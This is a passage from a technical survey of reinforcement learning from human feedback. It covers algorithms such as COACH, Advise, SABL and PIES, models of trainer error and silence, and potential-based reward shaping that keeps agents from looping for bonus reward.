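COACH was the only learner that could handle all three, provided it had a trace for the task reward. But each learner did best with the feedback its designers had in mind, so the table doesn't show which one suits people. The simulated trainer also computed advantages from the learner's actual policy, which no person could do. According to the published update rule, the TAMER in this test added each feedback value to a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's version moves a prediction towards that value.

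Wang also varied how often the simulated trainer gave advantage feedback. TAMER failed to converge when fewer than 60% of steps received feedback, while COACH performed about equally well at any rate from 30% up.

### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The physical test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could move forward or backward, turn either way or stay still. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to send +1, +4 or −1, and taught it five behaviours:

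- **Push–pull:** approach a pink ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- **Hide:** back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- **Ball following:** go to the ball.
- **Alternate:** travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder.
- **Cylinder navigation:** go to the cylinder.

COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes, including the time to check the result. For cylinder navigation, the trainer used a technique called luring. He first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally sent +4 to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

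TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, and it tended to forget old behaviours when it learned new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the forgetting. Using many rapid presses, they taught TAMER to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded this with a single press, and it drove forward. The weak praise had lowered the feedback it predicted for staying still, as in the calculation above.

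The trainer, one of the paper's co-authors, deliberately varied the size of his praise and let it fade over time, which is the kind of feedback COACH needs. The experiment is good evidence that a skilled trainer can use these techniques on a real robot, but it provides little evidence about trainers who don't know what an advantage function is.

### Deep COACH and the problem of old praise

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that works from screen images in Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, part of the network learns in advance to compress images. An added term in the update keeps the action probabilities close to equal, so that a few presses can change the learner's preferred action. Without it, trainers may see no response and give up.

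The learner had to walk to a gold block in one task and patrol the edge of a room clockwise in the other. Deep COACH learned both in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it patrolled with frequent stops and in some trials forgot what it had learned and never recovered. The original COACH did badly at both tasks and sometimes got stuck repeating one action, which no amount of feedback could change. The trainers were two of the paper's authors, who left a study of non-experts to future work.

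Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH reuses stored feedback, some of which may be relative to a policy that has since changed. Arumugam and colleagues weight each stored step by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was taken. This corrects for changes in how often the learner takes the action, but not for changes in how the trainer would judge it. In the three-action example, the middle action has a probability of 10% both early on, when it deserves praise, and later, when it deserves blame. Its weight is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, so the old praise still counts in full. The weights also assume that the learner samples actions from its policy, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable action so that trainers can follow its behaviour.

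Stored updates caused occasional lapses, such as cutting across the room during a patrol. Deep COACH usually recovered after a few more updates. Outdated praise could have contributed, but neural networks often lose learned behaviour for other reasons, and the experiment did not separate these causes.

*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) tested Deep COACH with feedback that was sometimes wrong. A scripted teacher labelled each action by comparing it with an expert's choice, and the program then flipped up to 40% of the labels at random. More errors made Deep COACH learn more slowly or perform worse, although it could still learn a pole-balancing task with 40% errors if it had unlimited feedback. Li and colleagues added a filter that identifies suspicious labels and reverses some of them, and this version learned from limited feedback with up to 40% errors.

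The filter assumes that each action in each state has one correct label. A trainer who praises the middle action early and punishes it later would appear to have made a mistake, and the filter might wrongly change her feedback. It can therefore fix accidental input errors, but could do harm when the feedback is policy-dependent.

### Trainers who give other kinds of feedback

The dog experiment found differences between group averages, so some trainers may well use fixed labels or ordinary rewards. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, therefore studied COACH with these signals in place of advantages and found that it ignores the discount factor γ. Suppose one choice gives a reward of 4 now and 10 a step later, and another gives 10 now and nothing afterwards. The second choice is better whenever γ is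 below 0.6, but COACH may learn to make the first because it behaves as though γ were 1.

Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They prove that it converges when the trainer gives one-step rewards, advantages, or labels of 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. Again, it converges to a local optimum or possibly a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead uphill. In a ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH learned well from all three kinds of feedback.

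The proof for fixed labels sums an endless stream of 1s for the trainer's preferred policy, which suits a continuing task. But in the episodic corridor, where reaching G ends the stream, the same labels would still make shuttling between B and C worth more than finishing. E-COACH adds later feedback to the credit for earlier actions, so it could learn to shuttle. COACH with λ = 0 would not, because each press would affect only the action it is about. However, that setting removes the long traces that helped COACH learn from the task reward and let the TurtleBot's trainer reward a whole approach at once.

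## Feedback and silence as evidence about the wanted behaviour

VI-TAMER, TAMER and COACH treat the trainer's feedback as numbers to add up, predict or multiply into an update. A Bayesian learner instead treats each press as evidence about which action the trainer wants, and many trainers in the dog experiments seemed to have this kind of learner in mind.

To build a learner that treats feedback and silence as evidence about the wanted behaviour, the designer needs a model of the trainer, including how often she makes mistakes and when she stays silent. If this model is wrong, the learner can become confident in the wrong behaviour.

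### Counting labels with Advise

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm that treats feedback as a "right" or "wrong" label on the action just taken. TAMER predicts the number the trainer would send, whereas Advise estimates whether the action was right, given that the label may be mistaken. Advise's model of the trainer has one parameter, C, the probability that a label is correct. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer and that errors arise only in sending it, as when she hits the wrong key.

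Suppose that before any feedback an action is equally likely to be right or wrong. A "right" label is C / (1 − C) times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, so it multiplies the odds that the action is right by that ratio. A "wrong" label divides the odds by the same ratio. The result therefore depends only on d, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones:

P(right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

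With d = 3, the probability is 0.999 if C = 0.9 but only 0.77 if C = 0.6. A less reliable trainer can still teach the learner, but at C = 0.6 she needs a surplus of ten labels to raise the probability to 0.98. At C = 0.5 her labels are random, so the probability does not change.

To choose an action, Advise also assumes that each state has exactly one right action. Each action's probability is then proportional to (C / (1 − C))^d, so a label on one action changes the probabilities of the others. When there are many alternatives, a "right" label narrows the choice much more than a "wrong" label does. With four possible moves and C = 0.8, one "right" label raises a move from 25% to 57%, while one "wrong" label lowers it to 8% and raises the other three to 31% each.

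A NeurIPS reviewer objected that counting labels essentially converts them into values, which Griffith and colleagues claim to avoid. Advise does count labels, but it does not maximise the count. At C = 0.9, an action with a surplus of ten labels is barely more likely to be right than one with a surplus of three, and Advise never adds an action's count to the counts for later actions.

### Noisy labels, sparse labels and a wrong value of C

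Advise works alongside a reinforcement learner trained on the task's coded reward. For each action, it multiplies the probability based on the trainer's feedback by the learner's probability, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Griffith and colleagues tested this combination on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated trainer. They compared it with three methods that first convert the trainer's labels into numerical rewards.

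They scored each method on a scale where 0 matches a learner without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible. When every action received a correct label, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best alternatives scored 0.58 and 0.16. When only half the actions received labels and 80% of those labels were correct, Advise still led in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09), but one alternative beat it in Pac-Man (0.25 against 0.13). With even sparser or noisier labels, Advise scored close to or above 0. Each alternative scored below 0 in at least one test.

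The simulated trainer made mistakes in exactly the way Advise assumes, treated only one action as right in each state, and never responded late. These results therefore show that the inference works when the model of the trainer is correct.

Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of C, using labels that were 80% reliable. With C set to 55%, Advise learned about as slowly as without feedback. With C set to 100%, it learned faster in both games than with the true value. The researchers warn that overestimating C can still lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare, because a mistaken label may then be the only one an action receives.

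### People as the source of the labels

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 volunteers. They all watched the same recorded games, in which Pac-Man paused after each move. The volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers set C to 0.7 and gave the labels to a learner that then played 1,000 games. Unlike Griffith and colleagues, the researchers judged each action separately, so several actions in a state could be good.

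| Source of the labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence would count as good | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence would count as bad | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers' labels were more useful than the simulated teacher's, which Cederborg and colleagues had not expected. The simulated teacher was based on one way to win and labelled other winning moves as bad, whereas people may have accepted several ways to win. The result is encouraging evidence that Advise's treatment of labels suits real people, although the pauses removed the problem of late presses.

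In the study by Cederborg and colleagues, volunteers stayed silent after 30% of the moves on average. The learner scored higher when it counted these silences as "good", even when the volunteers had been told that silence would count as bad. But labelling every recorded move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad", because the recorded play was better than random. Counting silence as approval could therefore have helped in this game whatever the volunteers meant by it, so the higher score doesn't show that people stay silent when they are satisfied.

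### Four ways to praise and punish

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) and *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) examine silence more directly. In both, participants trained a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog had to run towards the side it came from. Participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

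Loftin and colleagues sorted the training sessions into four strategies, based on whether the trainer gave feedback more than half the time after right actions and whether the trainer did so after wrong ones.

| Strategy | Usual response to a right action | Usual response to a wrong action | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 | 446 |
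| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 10 |

Trainers used the reward-focused strategy in 55% of the volunteer sessions but only 11% of the Mechanical Turk sessions. Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from online dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is common advice. In the larger of the two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use this strategy. Some of the Mechanical Turk workers trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, but this made no significant difference to the strategies they used.

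The frequencies therefore reflect who was recruited more than how trainers in general behave. They do show that a designer cannot give silence one fixed meaning, because silence from a reward-focused trainer suggests that the action was wrong, while silence from a punishment-focused trainer suggests that it was right.

### How much a silence tells the learner

Loftin and colleagues model the trainer in two steps. She first judges whether the action was right, and makes a mistake with probability ε. She then decides whether to respond. If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺, and if she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is

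- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a right action
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong action

A reward-focused trainer with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 is silent after a right action with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, and after a wrong one with probability 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, her silence makes it 86% likely to be wrong. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two values of μ swapped, silence makes the action 86% likely to be right. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is not evidence either way. The strategy does not affect the meaning of an explicit response. A reward, for example, makes the action 95% likely to be right whatever the values of μ.

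Treating silence as evidence lets a trainer with rising standards communicate them without punishing the learner. TAMER's robot dog kept standing by the wall when the praise stopped. A learner that modelled its trainer as reward-focused and put a 95% probability on standing there being right would lower that to 33% after two silences, and would try something else.

However, the model assumes that the trainer wants the same behaviour throughout, so strong evidence for an old standard makes it slow to learn a new one. Each reward multiplies the odds by 19, while each silence divides them by only about 6. If the dog had already earned ten rewards for standing by the wall, the trainer would have to stay silent 17 times before standing there became more likely wrong than right.

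### SABL and I-SABL

Loftin and colleagues built this model into an algorithm called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning). For each of the 12 places where a rat can appear, it keeps a probability for each of the dog's four moves, starting at 25%. After each move, it multiplies each move's probability by how likely the trainer's response would be if she wanted that move, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It then chooses the most probable move. SABL ignores the strength of the feedback and uses only the last signal the trainer gives for a move, so she can correct a mistake immediately.

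In the first volunteer study, SABL assumed a balanced strategy and so learned nothing from silence. It still learned the whole task in 53% of sessions. Two other learners averaged rewards of +1 and punishments of −1. The one that skipped silent steps, as TAMER does, learned the whole task in 17% of sessions. The one that counted each silence as a 0 in the average, as Cobot did, learned it in 19%.

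SABL's lead cannot come from interpreting silence, because this version did not use silence as evidence. One possible reason is that the averaging learners added up all the signals for a move, so a burst of mistaken presses did more harm than a single one. The study did not test this explanation separately. Dropout was also high, as only 71 of 126 people finished training at least one dog.

SABL needs to know the trainer's strategy in advance. I-SABL (Inferring SABL) estimates it during training. Once explicit feedback has made the right move clear in some situations, the program can check how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong moves there. It then uses that pattern to interpret her silences elsewhere. It alternates between estimating the strategy and estimating the wanted behaviour until the behaviour stops changing. In each situation it chooses the move with the highest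 score:

score = a × (rewards − punishments) + b × silences

The weight b is negative if silence seems to mean "wrong", positive if it seems to mean "right", and near zero if silence is uninformative. Without the last term, the score would depend only on Advise's count, d.

In the second volunteer study, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, and SABL, which still assumed a balanced strategy, in 23%. The two algorithms took about equally long to get half or three-quarters of the situations right, as one would expect if I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence. This is the best evidence from human trainers that a learner can use their silence. But many more participants than in the first study had experience of training dogs, and such people are the most likely to use silence informatively. The gain would probably be smaller with trainers like those on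 Mechanical Turk.

### Inferring a destination

The dog's moves did not affect where the next rat appeared, so the dog never had to plan. Loftin and colleagues also tested SABL and I-SABL on a 15-by-15 grid, where a simulated trainer taught the learner to reach one of 48 possible goals while avoiding either, both or neither of two kinds of obstacle. This gave 192 possible tasks (48 × 4). The learner worked out the best policy for each task in advance and used the feedback to infer which task the trainer was teaching. With a balanced trainer, I-SABL identified the task after 44 steps on average.

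A learner of this kind avoids a weakness of TAMER, which learns a route but not the goal. One reward for a step to the left is evidence for every goal that lies to the left. Once the learner has identified the goal, it can plan a route from cells where it has never received feedback, and could in principle plan a way round a blocked path. But the designer has to list the possible tasks and supply a planning method for each. If the trainer wants something that isn't on the list, the learner will choose the listed task that best fits her feedback and may assign that task a high probability.

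### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

The same reasoning can apply to other kinds of feedback. As Metz and colleagues describe it, the reward-rational choice model of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) represents demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and direct rewards as choices a person makes from a set of options. In a demonstration, the options are all the ways she could have done the task, and in a comparison they are the two behaviours she is shown.

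A common way to allow for mistakes is to assume that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(c) = e^(βv(c)) / Σ e^(βv(c′)), summed over all the options c′

Here v(c) is the value of option c under a candidate reward function, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. When β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best. The learner considers many candidates and uses Bayes' rule to favour those that make her actual choices likely. For a choice between two behaviours, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

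To apply it to reward and punishment, let the options be "good" and "bad". Suppose "good" is worth 1 more than "bad" after a right action and 1 less after a wrong one. The probability of a correct label is then 1 / (1 + e^(−β)), which is Advise's C. A β of 2.2 gives C = 0.9, and a β of 0.4 gives C = 0.6.

Different assumptions about the values lead to different learners. If the difference between "good" and "bad" grows with the importance of the action, the trainer will mislabel serious errors less often than trivial ones, which a single C cannot represent. If the value of "good" depends on how far the action exceeds what she expected of the learner, her feedback becomes policy-dependent, as in COACH. Adding silence as a third option lets the learner use it as evidence too.

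A shared formula also makes it easier to combine different kinds of feedback, because the learner can multiply their likelihoods. Metz and colleagues argue for mixing them and give the example of a household robot whose owners show it some things and comment on others. But people may be more reliable when giving one kind of feedback than another. If the designer sets β too high for comments, a few careless remarks can outweigh a careful demonstration.

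### When the model of the trainer is wrong

A learner that overestimates the trainer's reliability becomes overconfident. If the trainer is right 60% of the time and the learner assumes 90%, then after three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the learner estimates the chance of error at about 1 in 700, when it is really nearly 1 in 4.

No single value of C suits every task. Loftin and colleagues found that about 8.5% of explicit responses were mistaken in the volunteer studies and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. Their trainers judged a rat chase, which is easy to judge, whereas Cederborg and colleagues assumed an error rate of 30% for Pac-Man. Reliability can also change during a session. Metz and colleagues list the trainer's knowledge and exhaustion among the conditions that a model of feedback might need to record.

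A wrong assumption about strategy can do more damage than a wrong error rate. Loftin and colleagues measured how many steps their simulated trainers needed before the learner identified the task on the 15-by-15 grid:

| Trainer's actual strategy | SABL assumes balanced | SABL assumes reward-focused | SABL assumes punishment-focused | I-SABL infers the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 46.7 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 44.4 |
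| Reward-focused | 152.8 | 65 | Failed in most runs | 68.7 |
| Punishment-focused | 190.9 | Failed in most runs | 51.3 | 76.2 |

A learner that assumes the trainer's strategy is balanced learns slowly but fairly safely, because it ignores silence. If it assumes the opposite of her real strategy, it can treat her silence after each wrong action as approval. Inferring the strategy avoids both problems with little drawback, at least when the real strategy is among those the learner considers.

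Real trainers may also switch strategies. According to *Learning Something from Nothing*, another paper from this research, a learner can learn from missing feedback only if the trainer is consistent. In the larger volunteer study, about 85% of sessions followed one strategy throughout. One participant in the volunteer studies rewarded every correct response at first and later rewarded only some of them, at random. If such a trainer goes from staying silent after 10% of the actions she judges right to staying silent after 50%, the probability that an action met with silence is wrong falls from 86% to 63%. A learner that still uses the 86% estimate will start to doubt behaviour she is happy with.

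A trainer who is trying to teach may choose the feedback she thinks will help the learner most at that moment, rather than report whether each action is right. She might praise a clumsy first attempt or stop praising something the learner already knows. A learner that takes her praise literally would infer that the clumsy attempt was what she wanted. A learner that assumes careful teaching could make the opposite mistake and infer that an action is unimportant because she never praised it, when she had only looked away.

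Griffith and colleagues suggest estimating C during training instead of fixing it in advance. A program could check how often a trainer's labels for the same action agree. Under their model, two such labels agree 82% of the time if C = 0.9 and 52% of the time if C = 0.6. But this check detects only random mistakes. Cederborg and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If a trainer always praises the same wrong move, her labels always agree, so the program would rate her as perfectly reliable.

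## Adding human feedback to a task that already has a reward

Pac-Man and Frogger already had scores when Griffith and colleagues added a trainer. Many other tasks have a usable coded reward function, R, because software can easily detect that a robot has reached its charger or that a ball has knocked down nine pins. In these tasks, the trainer's feedback should only help the learner improve faster, while R still defines success.

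Adding human feedback to a task that already has a reward is reward shaping in the strict sense. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the learner trains on R + F, where R is the task's original reward and F is the extra reward, but the designer judges the result by R alone. The risk is that adding F changes which policy is best.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

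In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it was rewarded for part of each circle and was not punished for the rest.

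Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, the last move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward is worth 2 and a move back is still worth −1, so going forward and back earns 1 each time. The designer has created another positive circuit, which, repeated forever, earns more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

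### Scoring states instead of moves

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a score, Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that with this F, the best policies for R + F are exactly the best policies for R.

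If two states have scores of 1 and 2 and the discount factor is γ = 0.99, moving from the first to the second gives a reward of 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. Moving back gives 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01, which is discounted to −0.9999 because it comes one step later. The round trip totals −0.0199, so the agent gains nothing by looping.

The proof adds up the extra reward along any route s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

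The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the scores are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This total depends on the learner's starting state but not on its actions. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

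Shaping is safe even when the round trip produces a small gain instead of a small loss. If the two states have scores of −2 and −1, a round trip from the lower-scoring state nets +0.0398. Repeating it forever earns a total of 2, the same as stepping straight into a goal with a score of 0.

In an episodic task, the designer has to give every final state a score of 0. Otherwise the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish, and a robot in a maze would be rewarded for falling into a pit with a high score.

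A good potential can make a task much easier. In the corridor from A to G, with the coded reward of −1 per move and 0 for reaching G, let each cell's score be its state value V under the best policy. At γ = 1, the shaped rewards are:

| Cell | Score Φ | R + F for going right | R + F for going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −2 |

These numbers are the advantages of each move under the policy "always go right", because R + γV(s′) − V(s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). With shaping, even a myopic learner can choose correctly in every cell.

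A designer who already knew V would not need to train anything, but Klassen points out that a rough estimate may make a useful potential. In one experiment he describes, the learner crosses a square grid to the opposite corner, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. The potential is minus the number of moves to the goal, divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance or subgoals can shorten learning substantially.

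The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, and a misleading potential can slow it down. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, which is that without further assumptions about the task, an extra reward that lacks the potential-based form may change the best policy. A designer who knows more about the task has more freedom in choosing the extra reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to the reward that preserve the best policies.

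### Why key presses do not have this form

The corridor trainer gives +1 for a move towards G and nothing for a move away. To fit the formula, B and C would need scores that make the move from B to C earn 1 and the move back earn 0. At γ = 0.99, the only such scores are about −50.25 for B and −49.75 for C. Since G has a score of 0, the step from C into G would then need to earn 49.75, but the trainer gives it only 1. This is why she needed about 50 presses at the goal when she supplied all the reward.

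A trainer who punished every retreat as firmly as she praised every advance would come closer to the formula, but most people praise more than they punish. Her changing standards are a smaller problem, because Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential, the score given to each state, may change during learning, provided that the learner subtracts the same score when it leaves a state that it added on arriving. The main problem is that she judges moves, and usually no set of state scores would produce her judgements.

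Feedback without this form doesn't always do harm. Suppose the robot adds the trainer's presses to the corridor's coded reward. If each press counts as 2, turning back at C forever is worth about −0.5 and finishing is worth 2, so the robot finishes. If each press counts as 3, turning back is worth about 49 and finishing only 3, so the robot keeps turning back. Finishing is the better choice only while each press counts as less than about 2.05. In a larger task the designer would not know this limit, and an enthusiastic trainer who presses twice could exceed it.

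### Four places to put the trainer's signal

Some early systems, including the cake-baking robot, added the human feedback to the task's existing reward. Knox and colleagues argued against this, but noted that a learner could in principle use both signals.

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone tested eight ways to add human feedback to a coded reward. A person first trained a TAMER model, Ĥ, which a reinforcement learner then used alongside the coded reward. The best combinations outperformed both TAMER and reinforcement learning alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they tried the four successful methods on a second task and also let the trainer give feedback at any time during learning.

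The four methods use the predicted feedback Ĥ in different places. The weight β sets how much it counts.

| Method | How the learner uses Ĥ | What it maximises in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Adding to the reward | Learns from R + βĤ | R + βĤ, which may favour a different policy |
| Adding to action values | Adds βĤ to Q when choosing actions and when updating Q | R, if Ĥ and β stay fixed |
| Action biasing | Adds βĤ to Q only when choosing actions | R, once β has faded to 0 |
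| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β, and otherwise makes its own choice | R, once β has faded to 0 |

Knox and Stone found that action biasing and control sharing, which affect only the choice of action, worked best. Methods tended to do worse the more they interfered with the updates to Q.

The corridor example suggests why. With action biasing, the robot learns Q from the coded reward alone and uses the trainer's feedback only to bias its choice between moves. It never adds up her praise over time, so even a weight of 3 cannot make it loop.

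Mistaken feedback also does less lasting damage. Suppose the trainer has taught the robot to expect +1 for turning back at C. At γ = 1, the correct action values there are 0 for going right and −2 for going left. With a weight of 3, going left scores −2 + 3 = 1, and the robot turns back. Once the weight falls below 2, the robot goes right again. Q needs no correction, because her feedback never changed it. If the robot had added her feedback to the reward, Q would be wrong, and the robot would need new experience to correct it.

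Adding feedback to action values falls between these cases. The update to Q then contains γβĤ(s′, a′) − βĤ(s, a), which is potential-based shaping with a score for each action in each state. This has the same effect as giving Q different starting values, so the trainer's feedback gives the agent a head start that new experience begins to overwrite at once. Action biasing keeps her preference at full weight on every visit until the designer lets it fade, which may explain why it did better.

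Using feedback to influence the choice of action also fits what trainers seem to mean by it. If a press is a judgement about which action to take, the learner should use it when choosing an action, as Advise does.

These methods still need a schedule for β. If this weight fades too soon, the learner wastes good feedback, but if the learner follows bad feedback for too long, it may rarely try the actions it needs to learn about. The guarantee in the last two rows of the table holds only if the learner keeps trying other actions.

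### Turning any advice into a potential

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan et al., 2015) tried to keep both the trainer's freedom and the guarantee. Its method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), accepts any numerical advice and learns a potential from it. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi et al., 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, later showed that DPBA does not preserve the guarantee.

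Write A(s, a) for the advice about action a in state s. DPBA learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), by treating −A as its reward. Once Φ has settled, Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′). Rearranging this gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

The left side has the potential-based form and equals the advice exactly. Any advice, including advice to ride in circles, seems possible to make harmless.

However, the potential now depends on the action. The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state. To recover the best policy for R, the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back to its action values before it chooses. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that only the starting value of Φ matters, so a learner that starts it at 0 can skip this step. Behboudian and colleagues prove that the correction at each moment is the current value of Φ. The starting value is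 correct only for the first state and action the learner visits.

Without the correction, DPBA effectively adds the advice to the reward, which is the same problem as in the bicycle example. Φ is the discounted sum of −A, so Q − Φ is the value of R plus the value of all future advice.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this in a two-by-two grid, with a scripted adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. In results averaged over 50 runs, DPBA did not settle on the best policy, even with more exploration. The fault had not shown up in the original tests because they used only good advice.

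The obvious repair is to add the current Φ back. This restores the guarantee, and the corrected learner found the best policy despite the bad advice. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice.

A single step shows how good advice can lower the learner's rating of the action it praises. Suppose all values start at 0 and the learner takes an action that earns advice of +1. The shaping reward for that step uses the old values of Φ, so it is 0, and Q does not change. With a step size of 0.5, Φ for that action then falls to −0.5. When the learner next chooses an action, it adds Q and Φ, which gives −0.5 for the praised action and 0 for an action it has never tried.

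Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The learner keeps two separate values, Q for the coded reward and Φ for the advice, and chooses the action with the highest Q − ξΦ. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. This is action biasing, but the bias comes from the long-run value of the advice instead of the immediate prediction. PIES found the best policy with bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than the unaided learner in the small grid, a 20-by-20 grid and pole balancing.

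These results slightly overstate how well PIES would work in practice. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues let ξ fade over 5 episodes when the advice was bad and over 50 when it was good, but a designer wouldn't normally know which kind of advice to expect. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism of fixed schedules. It treats the choice between following the advice and following the learner's own values as a bandit problem, in which a program learns by trial which option brings more reward.

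PIES may also work less well with human trainers than in these experiments, where the advice came from fixed rules. Because PIES adds up future advice, a trainer who praises generously could still send the learner round a loop while ξ is high. This can't last, because ξ fades, but it could waste the early period, when the trainer's help is most valuable. A bias based on immediate feedback, as in Knox and Stone's methods, does not have this problem.

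### Human feedback in games with a score

Several systems for complex tasks have nevertheless gone back to adding feedback to the reward. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) let a person review recorded play from the Atari games Bowling and Skiing. She marks actions, and sometimes whole states, as good or bad. She can also say she cannot tell, or skip the rest of a recording. Because she works from recordings, it is always clear which action she is judging.

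A group of neural networks learns from these marks to predict the best action in each state. During later play, the learner earns a bonus of 1 when it takes the predicted action and the networks agree enough, and 0 otherwise. The agreement test is meant to prevent bonuses based on guesses about unfamiliar screens. But it measures the spread of the actions' index numbers, so networks split between actions 1 and 2 count as more confident than networks split between actions 1 and 6, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

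FRESH scored about 180 in Bowling, compared with about 150 for a human expert, and matched the expert in Skiing. Leading reinforcement learning algorithms did poorly at both games. Like the bicycle's reward, the bonus for actions is never negative, so Ng's theorem does not guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The scores are good evidence that the bonus did no serious harm in these two games, but not that it would be safe in a game where the player can return to an earlier state and collect it again.

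GUIDE similarly adds continuous human ratings to the task's own reward. *Pref-GUIDE* makes those ratings more consistent, but consistency alone does not make them potential-based, so neither system is guaranteed to leave the task's optimal policy unchanged.

In some newer work, software does the scoring. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, describes systems in which large AI models write reward code and revise it based on the results of training. It also cites Müller and Kudenko (2026), who use a model that handles images and text to update a potential from preferences between whole runs. This approach seems more promising for human feedback, because a judgement converted into state scores cannot reward the agent for repeating a loop.

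Changing the potential during training causes practical problems, however. Many modern learners store past steps and reuse them. If a stored step's shaping reward was computed from an old potential, its terms no longer cancel against those from the new one. According to the review, researchers don't yet know how the speed of such changes affects the stability of learning.

### When the coded reward is wrong

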